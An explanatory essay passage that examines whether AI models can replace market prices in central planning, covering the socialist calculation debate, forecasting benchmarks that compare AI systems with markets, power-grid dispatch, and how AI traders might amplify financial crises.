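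Local control also creates problems that no single car can solve. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* points out that a system of many agents can deadlock even if each agent is safe by itself. For example, two cars that meet in a narrow street could each wait for the other to back up.

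## Whether a central model can replace market prices

Market prices can coordinate the plans of separate decision-makers without a head office. In Friedrich Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it without having to know what caused the shortage. A central model that replaced the price would have to work out how much tin each manufacturer should give up, and do it again whenever conditions changed.

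Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any central body could replace market prices, and AI has reopened the argument. In August 2026 the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu argued that AI overturns the assumptions of the old debate and makes a socialist economy possible, according to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Much of the dispute also applies to a company deciding how much to leave to its branches.

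### The calculation debate

Ludwig von Mises began the debate by asking how a planner could choose between ways of making the same thing. Martinez, in *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, gives the example of a floor that could be wood, ceramic or marble. A builder in a market economy compares the costs. Without prices, the builder would know only how much timber one floor takes and how much clay and kiln time another takes, with no common unit for comparing them. Mises argued that prices for capital goods, the machines and materials used to make other things, arise only when their owners trade, so a state that owned all the capital goods would have no such prices, however intelligent and well-meaning its planners were.

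The socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planner could find the prices by trial and error. A planning board announces a price for every good, and the managers of state firms decide how much to buy and make at those prices. The board then raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything left over, until supply matches demand. Lange and his ally Abba Lerner took this procedure from Léon Walras's theory of markets, in which an imaginary auctioneer adjusts prices in the same way (Streetwise Professor, *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*). Lange later wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a "computing device of the preelectronic age" (quoted in Martinelli, *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*).

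Trial and error works well if conditions stay the same for long enough. Suppose the board's price for steel is 16 too low and each month the board corrects half the error. After four months the error is down to 1. But if the right price also rises by 4 every month, the error never falls below 4, and it rises back to at least 8 before each correction. A board with live data could correct prices every hour, so this problem is less serious than it was in 1936.

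In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek wrote that the problem of finding the best use of resources is "purely one of logic" for anyone who has all the relevant information. He thought nobody could ever have it all, because much of it is knowledge of particular times and places, such as which freight journeys will be half empty or who has surplus stock. He also called the economic problem "mainly one of rapid adaptation to changes". Hayek concluded that people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions and learn from prices what they need to know about everything else.

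Opponents of planning have since combined four claims that need different answers:

- The calculation is too large.
- Nobody can collect the data.
- Some of the knowledge can't be put into data.
- Some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people compete.

Martinelli complains that neither Mises nor Hayek made clear whether planning was impossible in principle or only in practice. The distinction matters for AI because better technology can speed up a calculation but can't collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet.

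### The size of the calculation

Boboc's *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?* cites an estimate that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion consumers means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take a leading supercomputer about 10.5 quintillion years. The estimate appears to assume that every unknown can depend directly on every other, so the work grows with the cube of the number of equations, to about 10^44 steps.

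Prices make the problem far smaller. A planner who knew how total demand responds to prices would only have to find 80,000 prices and could let each consumer decide what to buy. By the same cubic rule, one round of that calculation takes about 5 × 10^14 steps, which a supercomputer can do in well under a second. So Lange was roughly right about the computing, provided the planner already had the data.

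Linear programming, a standard way to solve planning problems, shows what those data are. Suppose a factory has 100 units of timber and 80 machine-hours. A table is worth 30 and takes two units of timber and one machine-hour, while a chair is worth 20 and takes one of each. The best plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, worth 1,800. The solution also puts a value on each input, which economists call its shadow price. One more unit of timber or one more machine-hour would add 10 to the value of the plan. A planner can therefore value a machine that nobody has ever sold, which partly answers Mises. But the planner must already know what tables and chairs are worth and how much of each input they use.

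In November 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which means the number of arithmetic steps is at most a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the numbers have. *Interior Point Methods* (Végh, 2020) contrasts such algorithms with the older, weakly polynomial ones, whose limit also depends on the number of digits.

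This is a major theoretical result, but it changes little for planners. They already had the simplex method, which is nearly 80 years old, and Huiberts said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) that nobody had ever seen it run slowly. The new algorithm also needs the same inputs as the old ones. If only 80 units of timber have reached the factory, the plan for 20 tables and 60 chairs is impossible, and the best plan is 80 chairs and no tables. A faster algorithm that still uses the figure of 100 will produce the wrong plan.

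Language models can now do much of the mathematical work as well. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) asked models to design methods for controlling stock, managing queues and choosing which products to offer. From a single prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best existing method on almost every problem tested, even when it had to finish its algorithm before seeing the particular cases. In all of these problems, someone had already specified the costs, the limits and the goal. For problems like these, the size of the calculation is no longer a good argument against central control.

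### Collecting the data

Large companies have collected local data centrally for decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Walmart began linking every store to its headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its system automatically generated each store's replenishment orders, and central managers rather than store managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as an early sign of what AI will do more widely.

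Walmart plans centrally, but its planners can look up what suppliers, landlords and workers charge elsewhere. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) argues that planning inside a company is viable only because outside markets provide such prices. When tin becomes scarce, a retailer's central model can cut its orders for canned food on the day the price rises, without any data from the mines. If the model set every price in the economy, it would have to find out about the shortage in some other way.

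The best-known attempt to do without market prices provides little evidence about whether a central model can replace them. In the early 1970s, Chile's socialist government built Cybersyn, a network that sent production data from factories to a central operations room. Martinez counts it as a failure because shortages and black markets spread while it was under development. But the government also controlled the prices of thousands of goods during that time, and a military coup in 1973 ended the project early.

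Even with honest reports and unlimited computing power, a planner may need more information than it can gather. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) studied how to divide goods among people who each know only their own preferences. They proved that any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable division must also reveal supporting prices, at which each person would choose what the plan gives them.

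Proving that a plan is best means finding a price that supports it. Suppose a planner gives the only spare scanner to hospital B and wants to be sure that hospital A shouldn't have it instead. If the planner knows from the messages that the scanner is worth at most 5 to A and at least 7 to B, the plan is right, and any price between 5 and 7 supports it. If, given the messages, the scanner could still be worth 8 to A and 7 to B, no single price is sure to support the plan, and the plan may be wrong.

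One price per good may not be enough when the value of one good depends on having another. A scanner, for example, may be worth little without someone to operate it. Finding the best division then generally requires messages that reveal a price for every possible bundle. L items make 2^L − 1 bundles, so 3 items require 7 prices and 30 items require more than a billion. Accepting a slightly worse division doesn't generally help, because even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as a single lot requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

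Segal presents the theorem as a formal version of Hayek's insight about prices. It shows that no planner can find the best allocation without in effect finding prices, but it doesn't show that only a market can find them. The theorem also applies to markets, and a market with one price for each good can't generally avoid it.

The task is much easier if the planner knows something about people's preferences in advance. If the goods are substitutes in a particular technical sense, one price per good is enough. If they are identical, the planner can get very close to the best allocation with few messages. A learned model could supply this knowledge from past purchases, which is probably where AI could help most. But that knowledge can go out of date. Spare beds in two hospitals may be good substitutes in a normal month, but in an epidemic a bed may be useless without a ventilator and a nurse,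 so the planner would need prices for bundles.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager whose customer asks for more time to repay a business loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and their past meetings, but she couldn't list the signs for head office.

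A bank manager may not have to list the signs she relies on, because a learned model can find patterns in recordings and outcomes. Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory can't replace, and cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute accepts this example but argues that driving is mostly perception and movement, while the manager interprets what people mean. It also points out that someone has to choose what to record. A bank might keep the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake or the pauses.

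The point about recording is the stronger of the two, because a model can't use a signal that never reaches it. Yet a bank could record the pauses if they turned out to matter. It would then take experiments to find out whether a model judges customers as well as the manager does, because the definition of tacit knowledge can't settle that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that models find patterns that no person knew about, for example in fraud detection. Some knowledge could therefore be gained under central control, as well as some lost.

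Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that people may keep some advantages. People are still better at many physical tasks and often better at reading faces and voices, as the bank manager does. They may also do better when situations are rare, and so have few records, or when personal tastes are unusual. A sudden change in conditions can turn ordinary cases into rare ones. The manager may lack experience with the new conditions too, but she can ask the customer about them that afternoon.

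### Knowledge that competition creates

Boettke argues in *The Wisdom of the Market* that prices emerge from real exchanges and don't exist beforehand for an algorithm to collect. Cosmos Institute makes the same argument about demand for the Sony Walkman. It argues that no amount of data on what people wanted would have produced the Walkman, because the product helped create the demand for it. Sony's market research consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach. He overruled his colleagues, and Sony launched the Walkman in 1979.

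The economist Israel Kirzner made a related argument about noticing opportunities. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her baby, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together at home for under a dollar. She had all the information but hadn't thought to use it. The argument is weaker against AI than it was against human planners, because a model can search through combinations of everyday objects without getting tired or distracted.

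Martinelli argues that AI can't replace entrepreneurs because it can't generate new goals. AI has already produced mathematics that wasn't in its training data, so it's hard to believe that it can't come up with anything new. But a mathematician can check a proof without asking the public, while even a more intelligent AI could only find out whether people will buy a new kind of music player by offering them one.

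A central body could also run trials, for instance by selling a new product in ten towns before deciding whether to make it for the whole country, but choosing what to try is difficult. A planner that followed the evidence in 1979 would have rejected the Walkman. In a market, an inventor whom one company turns down can go to another or start a business. The Walkman story supports having many independent people or organisations that can pay for a trial, even if they all use AI. If they all used the same model, though, they might all reject the same idea.

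### A model of central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn part of Hayek's argument into a mathematical model of one organisation. It has a headquarters and several local managers, who might each run one café in a chain. Each café depends on two assets, the premises and local knowledge, and the premises are worth nothing without the knowledge. Contracts can't cover everything that might happen, so whoever owns an asset decides what to do with it when something unforeseen occurs. The model has three stages:

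1. The parties agree who will own the assets.
2. Each party makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat.
3. They divide the income by the Shapley value. This gives each party the average of what it adds to the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join.

A manager who could earn more alone gets a larger share, and so has more reason to make an effort.

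If local knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is always better in this model. Headquarters gains nothing from owning premises it can't use without the manager. A manager who doesn't own the premises can earn nothing alone, and so has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood. This is close to Hayek's conclusion, although here it follows from incentives.

AI can change the result by making the knowledge transferable. Headquarters can then own both assets and direct the cafés together. The coordination gain is the number by which this joint direction multiplies the return on effort. For N similar managers, central ownership is better if:

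coordination gain > (N/K) · (1 + a(N+1)/(N−1))

Headquarters can process information from K cafés, and a is the share of the return that a manager could achieve without headquarters.

Suppose there are ten managers and a is 0.2. Under local ownership, each manager's incentive is 0.509. Of this, 9/22, or 0.409, comes from working with headquarters. The other 0.1 comes from working alone, and is half of 0.2 because the manager joins before headquarters in half of all possible orders. Under central ownership, the incentive is 0.409 times the coordination gain, but only for cafés headquarters can process. If it can process all ten, the gain must exceed 0.509/0.409, or 1.24, for central ownership to give stronger incentives overall. If it can process only five, the gain must exceed 2.49.

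The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a gain of 1.5 and five cafés processed, central ownership could still be better, for example if headquarters' effort mattered much more than the managers' effort.

The model does not represent time, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe its processing limit as applying within each decision cycle, so it can be extended to faster-changing conditions. If headquarters can process ten cafés a day but conditions start changing so quickly that it must replan twice a day, it can process only five each time. The threshold then rises from 1.24 to 2.49, even with the same computers and cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly say that local decisions may be better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. They still expect much more centralisation in the long run, as processing and communication get faster.

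The model is less relevant to market prices than its authors' references to Hayek suggest. Its managers can't cooperate without headquarters, so two cafés can't trade spare flour at an agreed price. Like Van Zandt's model, it leaves out markets. Goldfarb accepts that AI may centralise decisions within organisations but doubts that the model supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

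Goldfarb's main objection is that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to the branches. In many franchises, the local procedures are already in a manual, and the tacit knowledge is held at headquarters by people who understand marketing and supply chains. If AI can transfer that knowledge to a café owner, the owner may no longer need the chain. Platforms such as Shopify already provide small sellers with logistics and payments while leaving business decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this in their model, but argue that the centre keeps its advantage where the branches depend heavily on one another. The two sides disagree mostly about the size of the gain from coordination, which neither has measured.

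### If conditions stopped changing

If people's tastes, technology and supplies never changed, a planner could take years over the calculation. Lange's trial-and-error method would reach the right prices, and they would stay right. A bank could keep records until it knew whether a model was as good as its managers, and a planner would need to try each new product only once. Most objections based on computing, data collection, tacit knowledge and discovery would therefore be much weaker. They matter in practice because the planner has to finish before the answer changes.

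Nisan and Segal's result is a partial exception. With 100 items there are about 10^30 bundles, so communicating a price for each would take 40 trillion years at a billion prices a second. For the hardest problems of this kind, no amount of waiting would help.

Dishonest reports would also remain a problem. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, argues that comprehensive planning gives people reasons to hide the truth and game whatever measure the planner uses. A factory manager who can get an easier target by understating the factory's capacity has a reason to do so every year. Zou also asks who would choose the plan's goals. A model can find the cheapest way to provide more hospital beds and fewer new roads, but someone has to decide how many roads a bed is worth. Zou concludes that AI can improve planning inside companies and governments, as long as competitive markets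 continue around them.

Acemoglu's main worry is power. He points out that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s did not result from an error in calculating the right allocation. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, so a more accurate model would only have helped him find more.

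## How markets correct errors and how they amplify them

Markets can correct some errors without anyone diagnosing them. A grain trader who keeps paying too much runs out of money, while a government that allocates grain badly can carry on for years if nobody can remove it. Trading can also spread an error, because a falling price gives other people a reason to sell.

### Profit and loss as error correction

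A market price combines many people's estimates. If 100 traders each estimate the size of a harvest with a typical error of 10%, and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 1% because most of the errors cancel. But if the errors of any two traders have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all read the same reports, the average is typically off by about 7%, and adding more traders hardly improves it.

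Profits and losses then change how much each trader's estimate affects the price. Suppose traders bet on whether each loan in a group will default, and each divides their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they estimate. The price of a bet on default is then the average of their estimates, weighted by how much money each trader has. After each outcome, money moves to the traders who gave that outcome a higher probability, just as a lender shifts weight between two models using the same arithmetic. So profits and losses alone correct a price no faster than software could, and only after borrowers repay or default.

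Markets can react faster than learned models because people can trade on evidence before it reaches any dataset. Someone who hears that a local factory is closing can bet that afternoon that defaults will rise. The price of the bet rises, and a lender who sees it can tighten its rules without having heard of the factory, much as manufacturers in Hayek's example use less tin when its price rises, without knowing why it is scarce.

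Markets correct errors only if traders have different information or interpret it differently, and if the people who make the decisions bear the losses. A lender that sells its loans to investors can keep approving bad ones until the investors notice. Traders also have to stay solvent long enough to learn. One who borrows 90% of the price of an investment loses all their own money if the price falls by 10%, even if it recovers a week later, so a market can ruin people who were right too early. Other people also have to be able to withstand a firm's failure. When losses closed Zillow's house-buying business, people could still sell their houses to someone else.

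### How fast and accurate prices are

Richard Roll's *Orange Juice and Weather* (1984) tested how quickly prices absorb information. At the time, nearly all American frozen orange juice came from central Florida, where a hard freeze could ruin the crop. Roll compared the prices of orange-juice futures (contracts to buy juice later at a price agreed now) with the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts. Price changes during the day helped predict errors in the official forecast of that night's lowest temperature. Traders as a group therefore had useful information that the forecast lacked.

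Roll also found that weather explained only a few percent of the variation in prices, and could not find other news that explained most of the rest. His study is good evidence that prices absorb news quickly, but it also suggests that many price movements have little to do with news.

Prediction markets make accuracy easier to measure. A 30-cent contract that pays a dollar if an event happens implies a probability of about 30%. Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

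Language models forecast poorly when they can't look anything up. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them prices or web access. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who always gave the average frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216.

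Systems that can search for current information do much better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing them with forecasts from AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

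*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, in which professionals and bots answered the same questions. Ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Weighting forecasters by their record, as profit and loss do, can therefore matter more than having many of them.

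Matching the best human forecasters is easier than beating a market price. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than that price. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

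The prices became more accurate over those ten days. On 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084, and the price when forecasts were due had a score of 0.077.

AI and markets have also nearly tied in other tests. At the 2026 men's football World Cup, the betting market scored 0.469 and the best of four AI agents scored 0.471, according to *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026). Dominus describes a Financial Times test in which AI matched the market on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

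Some AI traders seem to beat prediction markets. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. FutureSearch, which builds one such system, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. If the bets were fair, the chance of multiplying a stake that much would be at most about 1 in 55,000. Luck is possible, because Kalshi has many traders and the most successful ones get the attention, but skill is more likely.

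Traders like these also make market prices more accurate, because they buy underpriced assets and sell overpriced ones. A market price in 2026 is therefore already partly an AI forecast. An advantage of the market is that it can keep replacing its forecasters as they become outdated. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites a benchmark on which language models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models access to search reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

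### Electricity: a central model that uses prices

Power grids combine a market with central control. Supply has to match demand within seconds, which is too fast for buyers and sellers to negotiate. In much of the United States, power plant owners tell a central operator how much they can generate and at what price. About every five minutes, the operator's software finds the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand without overloading any line.

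Suppose demand is 100 megawatts. One plant offers 70 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and another offers 60 at $50. The software uses all of the first plant's offer and 30 megawatts of the second's, and sets the price at $50, the cost of one more megawatt-hour. A planner would calculate the same shadow price, but here it comes from the owners' offers. Automatic controls also adjust some plants every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency at 60 hertz, and many generators respond to frequency changes by themselves.

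Several conditions make this central model workable. The owners' offers reflect their local knowledge of fuel costs and repairs, so the operator doesn't have to collect it. The physics of power lines is well understood and doesn't change. The operator has a single clear goal, can see within seconds whether supply matches demand, and keeps spare plants ready in case one fails. The software plans only the next few minutes, while the owners decide which plants to build and risk their own money on them.

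These conditions were not enough in Texas in February 2021. A winter storm froze gas wells and power plants just as people needed more heating. The grid operator, ERCOT, had to order power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more plants would have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid could have collapsed.

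The software could choose only among the plants that were still working. It also set prices too low because it treated customers who had lost power as a fall in demand. The price sometimes dropped to about $1,200 a megawatt-hour, well below the $9,000 limit, while millions of people had no electricity. The state regulator ordered ERCOT to correct this, but higher prices could not get frozen gas wells running again. Some of the power cuts also shut off equipment that supplied gas to power plants. Plant owners could have protected their equipment years earlier, but severe freezes were rare, and much of the harm from being unprepared fell on people who had no say.

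### Why speed and common data make crises worse

A sale can be a useful signal that something is worth less than people thought. It can also lower the value of what other investors own. If they then sell to protect themselves, the price falls further, whether or not the first seller was right.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how AI changes this. Each investor decides whether to stay or run (sell or withdraw money). Staying costs c, and it earns b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ, which each investor can estimate only roughly.

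Suppose at first that everyone who runs gets out. An investor who is undecided between running and staying treats every share of other investors running, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. For that investor, the chance that the system survives equals its resilience, θ, so staying breaks even when b·θ = c. A crisis happens whenever θ is below c/b.

Danielsson and Uthemann then assume that AI investors always get out in time, while human investors manage it with probability p. If AI makes up a share µ of investors, a crisis happens when resilience is below:

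θ* = (c/b) · [(1 − µ)·p + µ]

If c is half of b and p is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 when none of the investors are AI, 0.4 when half are, and 0.5 when all are. If resilience were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, going from no AI investors to all AI investors would raise the chance of a crisis from 30% to 50%.

Better information doesn't change the threshold in this model, but it makes the switch more abrupt. Fewer investors run by mistake when the system is sound, and nearly all investors run when it is not. If investors rely mainly on the same information, however, they can all run simply because each expects the others to. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer but crises faster and more severe.

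The model gives the direction of these effects but not their size, because nobody has measured b, c or p for a real financial system. Its results also have more to do with speed than with learning, since fast software with fixed rules would raise the threshold in the same way.

Speed also affects who loses money from a mistake. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, several banks that had lent to it held shares they needed to sell. Danielsson (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while the slowest, Credit Suisse and Nomura, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion. Banks learn from losses like these to sell faster next time rather than to lend more carefully.

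### Trust that grows in calm periods

Danielsson also warns that banks give AI systems more important tasks after seeing them perform well on routine ones, though almost all of that evidence comes from normal conditions. He describes banks as seeking profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. Data from the 999 days are a poor guide to that one, so AI has the least relevant information when banks need it most.

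An AI system that sets margins, the deposits that traders must put up against possible losses, can amplify its own errors. If it was trained only on data from calm markets, it may set margins too low. Traders then take larger risks for the same deposit, so exposure grows where the system underestimates risk. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that more data can't fully solve this, because each crisis differs in its details and nobody knows in advance how politicians and central banks will react.

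This argument also counts against human experts, who can't know those reactions either. AI adds the risk that many institutions will have the same gap. Danielsson expects most of them, and the authorities that supervise them, to use the same few models. A supervisor might then see every bank report the same low level of risk and take their agreement as evidence that the risk is low. Shared strategies were already dangerous before modern AI. In August 2007, funds running similar trading strategies sold their investments at the same time.

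### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a report by two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a mutual fund company had started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

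High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though hardly anyone wanted to keep what it was selling.

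As traders withdrew, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. People who could see that a large company was worth more than a cent a share had a strong reason to buy. Their buying would normally correct the price, but it had moved faster than most of them could check what was happening. The futures price began to recover only after an automatic five-second pause in trading gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

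These programs caused the crash without needing to learn anything. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be harder to contain, because it can trade across many markets at once and may learn to anticipate trading halts.

### What AI investors did in an experiment

*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested whether AI investors would start a run. The simulated fund had 50 investors, 30 of whom had to choose between withdrawing 1 immediately and staying. Staying paid 2θ, where θ measures the strength of the economy, but paid less if others left, because the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it paid out.

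If nobody else leaves, staying is better when θ is above 0.5. If all 29 others leave, the remaining investor's share of the fund shrinks to about 65% of its original value, so staying is better only when θ is above about 0.76. Between those values, the right choice depends on what the others do.

The researchers used two kinds of AI investors. The Q-learning investors learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds, keeping a running estimate of what each choice paid. The others were 30 separate runs of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reasoned about the problem from a written description.

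In the simplest version, the Q-learning investors all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The language models split when θ was in the middle range, despite identical instructions. Some predicted that the rest would stay, while others reasoned from the worst case and left.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was unchanged, and the language models behaved almost exactly as before. But the Q-learning investors left at nearly every value of θ, including values where staying was better whatever the others did.

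Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and never sits on any stove again. Each default lowered an investor's estimate of the value of staying by 10%. At θ = 0.8, the estimate should be about 1.6 if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row would reduce it to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1. The chance of this in any given five rounds is only about 1 in 3,000, but each investor met that value of θ about 20,000 times. After leaving, an investor saw what staying would have paid only when it experimented, which by the end of training was in fewer than 1% of rounds. A lender that refuses a whole group of applicants gets stuck in the same way.

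In another version, each investor received a slightly different estimate of θ. All the language models then reasoned the same way, working out a cut-off and leaving if their estimate fell below it. But because their estimates differed, 16 left and 14 stayed at θ = 0.55. Q-learning investors left too often in this version, but no longer all at once.

The experiment used one language model from 2025 and a very simple learning algorithm, and no outside buyers could rescue the fund, so its exact thresholds don't apply to real markets. But it shows that "AI" is too broad a category for predicting how a market will behave. It also complicates the worry about monoculture, because 30 runs of the same model produced different results from the same information.

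### When most traders are learned models

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that trading based on machine learning already accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. This is similar to older estimates for all automated trading, so the figure for programs that learn may be lower.

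Models could make markets steadier if they were less prone than people to follow the crowd. In a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own information, but they could still herd when following others was more profitable.

But models can also make the same mistakes without copying one another. Li and colleagues found that the sizes of different models' errors had an average correlation of 0.62 on events after their training data ended, up from 0.42 on earlier events. In the World Cup test, the agents seldom disagreed, and their unanimous picks were right only about two-thirds of the time. Agreement among several models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among people who have done separate research.

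Copying the price also makes it less accurate, even if copying is sensible for each trader. Suppose 90 of the 100 harvest traders use the market price as their estimate and only ten do their own research. The price then contains only ten independent estimates, so its typical error is about 3% instead of 1%, although it looks like the view of 100 traders.

Markets have a defence against this, because the less research others do, the more someone can earn by doing it. The defence works only if those who do the research have enough money to bet against everyone else and enough time for the price to move in their favour. It works best when prices drift away from what assets are worth over months. During a crash that lasts minutes, the few traders who disagree may be unable to act in time, and the rest may treat each fall in the price as new information. Danielsson points out that if trading systems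 also learn from those price movements, they train one another without anyone having designed them to.

### Decisions that no market corrects

Most high-stakes decisions in hospitals, courts and wars have no market price. If a sepsis alarm misses a patient, the patient bears the loss, and no competing alarm can replace it in time to help. Nobody could have made money by spotting the wrong database entry for the school in Minab, because the military keeps its targets secret.

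A doctor needs to know how a patient would do with a treatment and without it, but only one of the two will happen. Prediction markets could in principle forecast the results of some such decisions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that they rarely offer "what if" questions, partly because they have to refund every bet when the condition isn't met. AI forecasters will answer these questions immediately, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on "what if" questions than on ordinary ones.

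Even an accurate answer could mislead. If doctors send their sickest patients to intensive care, a good forecaster will predict more deaths among patients who go there than among those who don't. That forecast would be correct, but if a hospital closed its intensive-care unit because of it, more patients would die.

Markets can also fail to correct errors about rare disasters. A company that insures against a once-in-a-century flood can charge half the right price, take customers from more careful competitors, and still make a profit for decades. When the flood comes, the company may be unable to pay its claims.

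## When human judgement does better than the model, and when worse

In most hospitals and courts, no market can correct a model, and the usual safeguard is a person who can overrule it. People can notice facts that are missing from the model's data. But people, like models, learn from past cases, so a sudden change makes some of their experience out of date.

### When an expert's intuition is trustworthy

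The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was often excellent. Although they expected to disagree, they agreed in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, that intuition is trustworthy only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

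Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests detected it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. These signs presumably change little from year to year, and a nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill.

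Expert intuition depends on a regular environment and enough chance to learn it, and fast change can remove both. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Firefighters can't learn how such a building will behave from years of ordinary fires. People can also learn the wrong lesson when their predictions alter the outcome. One early 20th-century doctor seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands.

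An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein argue that real experts can often recognise when a case is unlike earlier ones, but that people are bad at telling their sound intuitions from faulty ones.

When the cues are weak, statistical rules usually do at least as well as people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rule predicted better in 63 of them, the two did about equally well in 65, and people did better in only eight. Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency. In one study, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A formula fitted to each clinician's judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it always gave the same answer for the same case.

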